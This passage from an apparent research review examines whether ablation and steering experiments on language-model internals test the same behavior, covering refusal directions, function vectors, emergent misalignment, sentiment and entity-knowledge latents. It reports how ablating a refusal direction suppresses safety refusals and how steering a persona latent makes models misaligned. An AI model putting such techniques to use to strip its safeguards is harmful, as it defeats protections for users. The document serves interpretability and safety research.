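| Harmful request | Ablation test | Not tested |
| Harmless request | Not tested | Steering test |

Arditi and colleagues removed harmful instructions that a model seemed likely to accept and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. Partly for this reason, the model refused almost every remaining harmful prompt and accepted almost every harmless one. The difference of means between the two groups therefore mixes the model's representation of harm with its representation of refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling "refusal direction" a functional description and writing that the direction could instead represent "harm" or "danger".

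Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information, a file they can't open, a question that is too vague, or an instruction from the company running them to avoid a topic. Neither test included these refusals. If they depend on other components, the direction is necessary only for refusals of harmful requests, and the share of all refusals that depend on it could be much lower than the published results suggest.

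It was reasonable not to run the ablation test on harmless requests, because on most of them the activation has almost no projection on the refusal direction, so ablation has almost nothing to remove. Arditi and colleagues measured this in the smallest Qwen model at the last token of the prompt. Similarity to the direction was very high for 128 harmful instructions that the model refused, and low for 128 harmless ones that it accepted. This contrast also helps give "on" the same meaning in both tests. Adding the average difference between harmful and harmless activations to an average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful activation, so steering used a strength that occurs naturally. But this holds only at the layer and token position where Arditi and colleagues computed the difference, and they added the same vector at every token, including those of the reply, where the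 natural values may be different.

The defence answers the complaint that Arditi and colleagues should have swapped the two prompt sets, but it doesn't cover harmless requests that a model refuses. In those cases there is a refusal that ablation might remove, depending on whether the refusal relies on this direction.

### Judging harm and declining to answer

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four combinations of harmful or harmless requests and refusal or acceptance. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At each position, they tested whether activations for the unusual cases, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, were closer to those for refused harmful requests or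 accepted harmless ones.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests were closer to accepted harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the formatting tokens after the request, so this result favors calling the one they chose a refusal direction. It also suggests that wrongly refused harmless requests, which their tests left out, may involve the same direction as refusals of harmful ones.

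*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also gives the counterargument that the model may misclassify the unusual cases, accepting some harmful requests because it represents them as harmless. The later position could then represent harm too, including the model's errors. Grouping can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

In Llama-2, a harmfulness direction computed from activations at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to the refusal direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. Two almost perpendicular directions therefore pass the sufficiency test that Arditi and colleagues used, so the test can't show which of them represents refusal.

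To separate them, Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task. They append a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, a harmful request leads to a negative reply and a harmless one to a positive reply. The added question reverses this, so a direction that represents harm should push the answer toward "Certainly", while a direction that triggers words of refusal should push it toward "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the typical results with two requests:

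| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | Added: "No" |

The cake result is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb result is more informative because the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly".

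The share of answers that flip is less certain. Reblitz-Richardson ran the harmfulness half of the test on other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of the judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially reversed 23 percent, but in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size, it reversed none and pushed replies toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

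What counts as refusal in this task is also disputed. When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary online, a reader asked whether "refusal rate" in the reply inversion results was simply the rate of "No" answers. Jiachen Zhao, the first author, confirmed that it was. In the earlier steering experiment, it had meant the rate of phrases such as "Sorry". The reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", then it has not produced a refusal, which might count against the original claim that the direction controls refusal.

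Zhao replied that the name describes what the direction does. Depending on the context, it leads the model to decline or to produce other words with a negative meaning, which may be shallower than the reader's idea of a true refusal. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". Zhao said the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

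The reader's objection seems right. A model that may answer only "No" or "Certainly" has no permitted way to decline, so the task can't distinguish a decision to decline from a tendency to produce negative words. But the task was meant to test whether the refusal direction is simply a judgment of harm, and it gives fairly good evidence that the direction is not. The change in scoring still matters for a claim of sufficiency, because the two experiments count different outputs as "refusal".

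The reply inversion task uses only steering, but ablation can address the same question. If moral judgment also depends on the refusal direction, removing the direction should impair it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the effect depends on the model. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, ablation lowered refusal from 25 percent to zero and hardly affected moral judgment. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 75 to about 60 percent, while ablating random directions left it at about 75 percent. The Llama direction therefore seems to be involved in more than refusal. This doesn't contradict the reply inversion results, because moral judgment is broader than judging whether a request is harmful. But a clean separation between judgment and refusal in one model may not hold in another.

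### Refusals for reasons other than harm

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested many of the refusals that Arditi and colleagues had left out. They built 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Some were requests that a model should refuse for safety or policy reasons, such as requests for hate speech or for advice that needs a qualified professional. Others were requests for something the model couldn't do, treated the model as if it had a body, or were too vague to answer. Another set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each set.

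In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from safety and policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those from unanswerable or vague requests. This suggests that different kinds of refusal have related but distinct representations.

Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on the same 200 prompts, chosen so that the unedited models refused half of the 100 that called for refusal and half of the 100 benign ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92 percent. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The main exception was the direction from incomplete requests, which raised the rates to only 65 and 70 percent in Llama and left them almost unchanged in Qwen, at 50 and 47 percent.

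This partly supports the original claim. Directions from different kinds of refusal can all act as a general control for refusing, which would be surprising if each kind had its own mechanism. But Joad and colleagues report these results at strengths where most rates are close to 100 percent, which could hide differences between the directions. They note that directions from the non-safety refusals reached these rates slightly more gradually. Results at weaker settings are therefore a better test of whether the directions are interchangeable.

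The similarity also depends on scoring each reply only as a refusal or not. Directions from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality, those from prompts that treated the model as human produced replies about not being human, and those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Most of these directions were sufficient for the behavior in the models tested if it is defined as declining for any reason. If it is defined as declining because the request is dangerous, a reply about not having a body should not count.

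Ablation showed larger differences, but Joad and colleagues describe them in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the text, they write that removing the direction from safety refusals made safety refusals collapse and brought wrongful refusals of benign prompts close to zero, while 30 to 50 percent of refusals of unanswerable or vague requests remained. A table of results from a pooled test set gives a much weaker effect. It lists the share of prompts that a model refused before the edit but not after it:

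| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety refusals in one dataset | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From harmless requests that sound dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

If safety refusals had collapsed in every model, Gemma's figure could be 1.8 percent only if the pooled set contained very few safety refusals. However, both the text and the table indicate that the safety direction alone doesn't account for all refusals.

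The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for a version of the original claim. Removing the single direction found from the mixture stopped most refusals in all three models. So one direction can be necessary for most refusals of many kinds, at least when the prompts used to find it include all of those kinds. Removing a direction found from only one kind of refusal usually had a much smaller effect, which is a reason to doubt that a direction from harmful requests alone would be necessary for refusal in general.

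### How many directions control a refusal

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably. Adding directions should make both steering and ablation more effective up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was also coherent.

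For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models. Steering with one direction was nearly as effective as steering with more, and removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests. This clearly confirms the original paper's main result, two years later, on the kind of prompts it used. The direction isn't unique, however, because Wang and colleagues extracted directions by three methods and found that distinct directions gave comparable control. All three methods worked in Qwen, and two worked in Llama.

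They also studied what they call general refusal, where the model is instructed to refuse every request. They computed new directions by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Even five directions didn't give reliable control. In Llama, steering improved little beyond three directions, and ablation remained ineffective in every setting. In Qwen, ablation could change whether the model refused, but it also made many replies incoherent.

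One part of this experiment comes close to using matched pairs. Wang and colleagues steered on 50 harmless questions, then ran ablation on the same questions with an added instruction to refuse everything. The model refused only because of that instruction, so differences in topic can't explain why ablation failed. However, they chose the layers for steering and ablation in different ways.

The comparison between the two kinds of refusal has another weakness. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had replied, but took the general directions from the end of a finished reply. A direction that represents having already refused may not work well for preventing a refusal. General refusal may therefore seem to need more directions partly because its directions were taken after the reply.

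A further test avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues already knew that ablating the safety directions could suppress refusals of harmful requests. When they ablated the same directions in a model instructed to refuse everything, it had little effect on general refusal, but it still suppressed refusals when the instruction was to decline only harmful requests. The narrower instruction probably acts through the model's existing response to harm, while an instruction to refuse everything gives the model a reason to decline that doesn't depend on harm.

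When a model is told to refuse everything, its refusal of a harmful request therefore resembles the earlier example of a behavior with a second cause. Steering on ordinary harmless requests couldn't have revealed that cause.

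## Other published claims and what audits of the literature have counted

The refusal direction is the best-known example, but researchers have also paired removal and addition tests for other behaviors, including learning a task from examples, emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data), and sentiment. In each case, the results depend on the prompts, the model, and the scoring rule.

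### Function vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will usually write "small". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the answer. They corrupted ten-example prompts by shuffling the answers, so that no rule connected inputs to outputs. In each corrupted run, they replaced one head's output with its average over the intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used ten heads.

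For the addition test, they added this vector at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. They tried it on shuffled prompts and on prompts with no examples at all, and averaged the results over six tasks:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 0.55 |
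| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% | 0.82 |

The last column divides each rise by the largest rise possible. The base rate is high for shuffled prompts because a model can guess some tasks from the answers alone, for example when every answer is a capital city. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model already answered correctly after ten intact examples, so each accuracy with the vector is the share of those questions that it restored.

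Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the removal test. They ranked the heads of 12 models by nearly the same measure and ablated 1 to 20 percent of them, replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks. This keeps the head's typical output but erases the information about which task the prompt demonstrates. Accuracy on intact ten-example prompts fell substantially, and much further than when they ablated random heads. They also ran an addition test in the same models, where adding function vectors to shuffled prompts restored most of the accuracy in all but Pythia 2.8B.

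This design is nearly sound. An intact prompt and its shuffled version differ only in which answer goes with which input, so they are nearly a matched pair, and both tests measure accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads by how well those heads restored a task, so the ablation result is independent evidence. The refusal study, by contrast, had already used a steering test to choose its direction.

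The tests still differ in which tasks they used. The ablation test used 19 tasks that had played no part in choosing the heads, whereas the addition test used 40, so at least 21 of those were not in the ablation test. If all 40 came from the paper's list of 45 tasks, those 21 had also been used to choose the heads. Reporting both effects for only the 19 held-out tasks would remove this difference.

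The evidence is more one-sided for ordinary text. Todd and colleagues added the vector for antonyms to sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and the share of completions that contained the antonym rose from 0.3 to 67.7 percent. This shows that the vector can trigger the task in natural text, but not that the model normally uses a similar representation there, as they suggest. If the wording of a sentence makes clear that a French translation comes next, a model might produce it without using the heads that the vectors are built from. Ablating those heads on such sentences would test the suggestion. Yin and Steinhardt did ablate heads on ordinary text, but they measured only how much a longer context improved the model's predictions, not whether the model could still perform a particular task.

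Yin and Steinhardt also found that the scoring rule can change which heads seem to matter. Earlier researchers had credited in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured accuracy after ten examples, ablating function-vector heads did more damage. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, as long as the ablation left the top 2 percent of function-vector heads intact.

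The term "in-context learning" had been used for two behaviors that depend on different heads. If a study measured one behavior when ablating heads and the other when adding vectors, its two results would be about different behaviors even if both tests used the same prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The original model almost never does this. A removal test therefore has to use the fine-tuned model and an addition test has to use the original, but both tests can use the same questions.

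Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this design at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents and picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. Raising one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. Both tests used the same 44 questions and the same grader. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also raises latents in aligned models and lowers them in misaligned ones.

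The objection to split-prompt designs doesn't apply here. Using the same questions in both models even has an advantage, because differences in topic or format can't explain the results. The fine-tuning, rather than the wording, makes the behavior occur.

The edits are less well matched. For each test, Wang and colleagues looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. That strength may be quite different from how much fine-tuning had changed the latent. Lowering a latent also differs from ablating it. Ablation turned (3, 4) into (0, 4) in the earlier example, but subtracting five units along the direction would give (−2, 4). Misalignment could then fall partly because the edit pushed the model toward the opposite of a toxic persona. Copying the latent's value from one model to the other, question by question, would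 avoid both problems.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction by comparing a misaligned model with the model it came from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes their ablation results. Ablating the direction at every layer reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent, and ablating it at one layer reduced the rate to 4 percent. Ablating the same direction in models that Soligo and colleagues had fine-tuned on other data removed 90 and 78 percent of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different fine-tuning datasets lead to much the same direction.

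That conclusion seems to depend on the datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared models fine-tuned on requests for advice with models fine-tuned on code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, which is close to perpendicular. Li and colleagues then ablated each direction in the model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice:

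| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model fine-tuned on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the direction from the code model more than tripled the misalignment. The cause is unclear, especially as the comparison doesn't include a random direction, but the result is clearly incompatible with a single direction being necessary for emergent misalignment in general. Here the claim is too broad because it generalizes from one group of training datasets, rather than from one group of prompts. A direction from advice data may be necessary for the misalignment that advice data causes but irrelevant to misalignment from other data.

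### Necessary for learning or for behaving

Nadaf makes the claim explicitly, under the heading "The subspace is necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment". To find this subspace, a small set of directions, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice on the same responses, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf fixed the subspace before any fine-tuning, which rules out choosing it for its effect on the fine-tuned model.

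The tests then shared 83 groups of questions and one judge:

| Edit | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 27.5% |
| Remove the subspace from the finished fine-tuned model | Falls by 36% of its original level |
| Add the subspace to the original model, in increasing doses | 0.0% rises to 45.4% |

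These are good controls, and the rates are comparable because the questions are shared. But the necessity claim rests on an edit made during training (first row), while the sufficiency claim rests on one made as the model answers (last row). The third row is the natural counterpart to the last, and its effect is much weaker. Nadaf points this out and concludes that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form but carries only about a third of its expression afterwards. The rest may arise through other routes, or removing the subspace may be a weaker edit at that stage. "Sufficient, and partly necessary" would better describe the finished model's behavior.

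Another possible explanation for the training result is that removing the subspace prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data at all, rather than from generalizing it. With the subspace removed, the model stopped giving that advice, and its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf had set five points as the largest acceptable drop. Nadaf cautions that the measures of learning and generalization aren't independent, because both come from the judge's alignment score.

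The scoring rule also affects the addition test. An answer counts as misaligned only if the judge rates it as both badly aligned and reasonably coherent. At doses above the range in the table, the measured rate fell because so many answers were incoherent. At the first dose above that range, 87 percent of the coherent answers were misaligned. Someone who looked only at the overall rate might think the larger dose had made the model safer.

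Nadaf also discusses a result from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 percent, but it fell when they projected the direction out instead. They suggest that subtracting a fixed amount pushed the model so far in the opposite direction that training overcompensated. They ran each experiment only once and steered during training, so the result doesn't directly undermine OpenAI's results. But it is a good reason not to treat negative steering and ablation as interchangeable.

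Ablation and steering tests that use the same questions can be compared, but they may support a claim about only a small part of the behavior if those questions aren't representative. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on a broader set of 48. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from that data and how bad the answers were averaged −0.73.

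### Sentiment directions

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for one direction that separates positive from negative text. They computed it from short template reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and then tested it on other text. Their removal and addition tests had very little in common:

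| | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Real movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank | One invented positive review |
| Task | Label a review as positive or negative | Continue the review |
| Model | Pythia-1.4b | GPT-2 small |
| Result | 76% of above-chance accuracy lost | Continuations became steadily more negative |

The table assigns models based on how Tigges and colleagues divided the work, using GPT-2 small to continue reviews and Pythia-1.4b to classify them. Removing the direction had a large effect. If accuracy had started at 100 percent, with 50 percent expected by chance, losing 76 percent of the above-chance accuracy would leave it at 62 percent. Ablating the direction only at commas caused a 36 percent loss, which suggests that the model collects a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it.

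Combining these two results into one claim would be hard to justify, because labeling a review and writing one are different behaviors, and a direction could matter for both in one model and for only one of them in another. The addition test also started from a single prompt. Tigges and colleagues were wary of pushing activations outside their usual range, and treated the steering result as support for the findings of a better experiment.

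That experiment used 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews, with opposite sentiment and the same number of tokens in each pair. It replaced one phrase's value along the direction with the other's at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b, which keeps the edit within the natural range. It used one model, one task and one score. The best direction reversed the model's label in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. On template reviews with new adjectives, the same method reversed the label in 100 percent of cases.

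The drop from 100 to 53.5 percent is a reason to be cautious about results from template prompts. The drop was even larger for a direction computed by difference of means, which reversed 81.8 percent of the template reviews but only 17.4 percent of the real ones. These figures are probably somewhat favorable, because Tigges and colleagues trained the best direction specifically to reverse labels on template reviews and reported the best layer for each method. They also left out the 17 percent of real phrases that the model didn't classify correctly.

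The pairs were matched only in length and format, so the phrases could differ in topic as well as sentiment. This matters less than if the researchers had copied the whole activation, because they changed only one direction. But the swap can't separate necessity from sufficiency, because giving a negative review the value from a positive one removes the negative sentiment and adds positive sentiment in the same step. The researchers could have separated the two by setting the value to a neutral level and measuring how much of the original label remained.

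### How often papers state their assumptions

Individual cases can't show how common these problems are. Two groups have audited the literature more broadly, though they were looking for other things.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, studied whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must be true for their causal conclusions to follow. For example, a researcher who concludes from an ablation that a model doesn't use a concept has to assume that the ablation removed all of the model's information about it. Lin and Liu object when a paper instead treats a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as enough to establish the causal claim, and they call this validation-metric substitution.

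They chose ten papers from four areas of interpretability, including well-known work on circuits and sparse autoencoders. One coder searched each paper's main text and answered four questions. Two other coders then answered the same questions for 30 papers, working independently:

| Question | Ten papers, one coder | Thirty papers: raw agreement | Thirty papers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 an implicit one | 80% | 0.56 |
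| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric replace the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Values around 0.5 are moderate, and 0.26 is low. The coders often disagreed about whether an informal remark about limitations counts as a partial statement of assumptions. Lin and Liu think this disagreement strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognize, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were too vague.

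A more basic problem with the larger audit is that its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, and call this finding robust. But an abstract doesn't normally reveal whether the paper has such a section, so the coders would have found almost none even if many of the papers had one. The evidence on this point comes mainly from the ten papers whose main text the coder searched.

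The count of substitutions is also uncertain. Where the two coders disagreed, using the more lenient answer gave 19 of 30 papers and the harsher one gave 26. Even the lower figure is a majority, but it too comes from abstracts, where authors have little space to state assumptions. Under the lenient rule, substitution appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders and in two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the lower rate to published warnings about how patching can mislead, which is plausible but hard to establish from seven papers. They chose the original ten deliberately rather than at random, and say that the results are not an estimate of how common the practice is.

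None of the four questions is about which prompts a paper used for each test. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: the components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the property of interest. They don't list the assumption that two tests on different prompts measure the same behavior, although their approach could easily include it. A paper that used different prompts for each test might therefore have passed their audit by stating other assumptions clearly, and one with carefully matched prompts might have failed because it lacked a dedicated section.

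### How often the wording exceeds the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers describe their results in stronger causal language than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the method and the wording of each claim on the causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactual. Predicting a concept from activations is an associational method, while ablation and steering are interventions. For wording, "correlates with" counts as association, "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. They counted a gap when a claim's wording was on a higher rung than its method.

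Of the 185 claims Joshi and colleagues could score, 46.5 percent had no gap, 41.1 percent had a gap of one rung and 12.4 percent had a gap of two. In total, 53.5 percent had a gap (95 percent confidence interval about 44 to 63 percent). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause. When they treated 12 of the gaps as conventions of phrasing, the rate fell to 47 percent.

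A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human supervision. When the researchers checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, 84 percent needed no correction. They then gave the same claims and coding rules to seven models, including Opus 4.5 again. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 percent depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found 41.9 percent this time, with a fixed prompt and less human involvement. Agreement about the wording was 0.56 on a scale similar to kappa, below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. "Roughly half" is therefore a reasonable summary, but another reading of the same rules could give a figure quite a bit higher or lower.

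The coding guide classifies ablation as an intervention but "necessary" as a counterfactual word, so a paper that ablates a component and calls it necessary has a gap regardless of how it chose its prompts. This is probably too strict for language models, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with and without the component. The guide also puts "encodes" on the highest rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. Using the checklist's placement would eliminate many of the two-rung gaps, which typically come from papers that predict a concept from activations and then write that the model encodes it.

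Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the gap rate as a sign that the underlying findings are wrong. They measured how a reader might interpret a sentence, and coded hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. One of the papers they used to calibrate the ratings was worded much more strongly than its method supported, yet several groups had replicated its results.

Their dataset records each claim's wording, method, location and any attempts at replication, but has no field for the prompts. They describe generalizing from a single distribution as a common pattern, but don't count the papers that do it. The gap score couldn't reveal a mismatch between prompt sets either, because ablation and steering are both interventions, and a study gets the same method rating whether it runs them on matched pairs or on health questions and recipes.

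Neither audit recorded whether necessity and sufficiency tests used the same prompts, so it is unknown how often papers combine mismatched tests. The studies of refusal, function vectors, emergent misalignment and sentiment can't be used to estimate this, because they are prominent examples rather than a random sample. To produce an estimate, an audit would have to start with papers that report both tests and record the prompts, the model, the timing of the edit and the scoring rule for each test. It would have to read the methods sections and appendices, because abstracts very rarely contain that information.

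## What happens when both tests use matched prompts

If necessity and sufficiency tests disagreed only because researchers ran them on different prompts, matching the prompts should make the results agree. In October 2026, Che and Li tested this on components that other groups had linked to particular behaviors. They swapped each component's natural values between matched prompts and measured how much of the behavior transferred. Adding and removing gave almost the same result for a set of grammar features in a small model, but very different results for components that track whether a model has information about a person, film or place.

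### Latents for known and unknown entities

Some of these components came from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of why models sometimes make up an answer and sometimes admit that they don't know. The researchers had Gemma 2 complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, such as a statement naming a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

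They then used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that were active at the last token of a name mostly when the entity was known, or mostly when it was unknown. They ranked each latent by its worst score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for films would rank low. The best unknown-entity latent was active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist, and on a film called "20 Angry Men". The best known-entity latent was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

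To see whether the latents affected behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model decline almost all of them. Removing the latent's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which has much the same effect as ablating it at every layer, made the model decline far fewer. They concluded that the direction plays a crucial role in this kind of refusal.

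Both tests used the same questions, which was possible because the unedited model declined some and answered others, so the rate of declining could rise or fall. The edits differed much more. Steering changed one layer, at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's turn, and added a vector about twice as long as the activation. The weight edit affected every layer and token, and could remove only what the model would have written there.

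### Steering far beyond the natural range

Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities. They measured knowledge abstention, meaning replies that give no real answer because of uncertainty, a stated inability to answer, a refusal, or a rejection of the question's premise. Steering raised the rate from 33 to 79 percent. They scored the replies with a judge model, whose labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. When they instead searched the same replies for set phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, the steered rate was 92 percent. The scoring rule therefore changed the size of the effect considerably, but steering clearly worked under both rules.

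The latent had to reach an unusual value to do this. Across another 400 questions, its median value at the last token of the name was about 5, and its maximum was about 32. The published steering pushes it to about 118. Che and Li set the latent to two different values at that one token and compared the results with the unedited model:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Rate of abstention |
|---|---|
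| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, higher than about 95% of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. The extreme value raised abstention by 12 points.

The 46-point rise came from editing several tokens, while the 1.5- and 12-point rises came from editing one, so the gap between 1.5 and 46 points can't all be attributed to the strength of the edit. The effect of strength at a single token is the difference between 1.5 and 12 points. Most of the remaining difference, between 12 and 46 points, probably depends on how many tokens are edited. A natural value at all of those tokens might have had a larger effect than 1.5 points.

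A second experiment tested the known-entity latent without extreme values. Che and Li collected 500 pairs of questions that named the same entity in two ways, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is *BFP4F*?" The model's answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common name, which also raised the latent's value. If the common name improved accuracy by raising the latent, copying the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should have recovered the lost accuracy.

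Copying the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Copying the entire activation at the same layer and token raised it by 10.6 points, nearly the whole advantage. The useful information was therefore present at that token, but the latent didn't carry it. These pairs are very closely matched, since the entity, the question and the correct answer stay the same. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than abstention, so it is better evidence of what the latent represents than of whether it makes a model decline to answer.

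Che and Li use these results to separate control from sufficiency. Steering shows control, meaning the output is sensitive to the component. They call a component sufficient only to the extent that values from natural inputs reproduce the behavior. Under these definitions, most sufficiency claims in the interpretability literature that rest on steering alone would count as claims of control.

### Installation, removal and rescue

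To measure sufficiency in this stricter sense, Che and Li pair a target prompt, on which the behavior is more likely, with a comparison prompt. In the entity experiments, the target prompt is a question about an unknown entity, and the comparison prompt is the same type of question about a known one.

Let Y₁ be the average rate of the behavior on the unedited target prompts and Y₀ the rate on the unedited comparison prompts. The difference, Y₁ − Y₀, is the natural contrast. Installation copies the component's value from each target prompt into its comparison prompt, and removal does the reverse. If I is the rate on the comparison prompts after installation, then

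installation = (I − Y₀) / (Y₁ − Y₀)

If R is the rate on the target prompts after removal, then

removal = (Y₁ − R) / (Y₁ − Y₀)

Each score is the fraction of the natural contrast that the swap accounts for. An installation score of 1 means that the component's value alone makes the model respond to the comparison prompts as it does to the target prompts. A removal score of 1 means that taking the value away makes the model respond to the target prompts as it does to the comparison prompts.

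Rescue starts with a different edit, at an earlier layer of the target run, that changes both the component and the behavior. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores the component to its natural value at the later layer. If U is the rate after the earlier edit and S is the rate after the restoration, then

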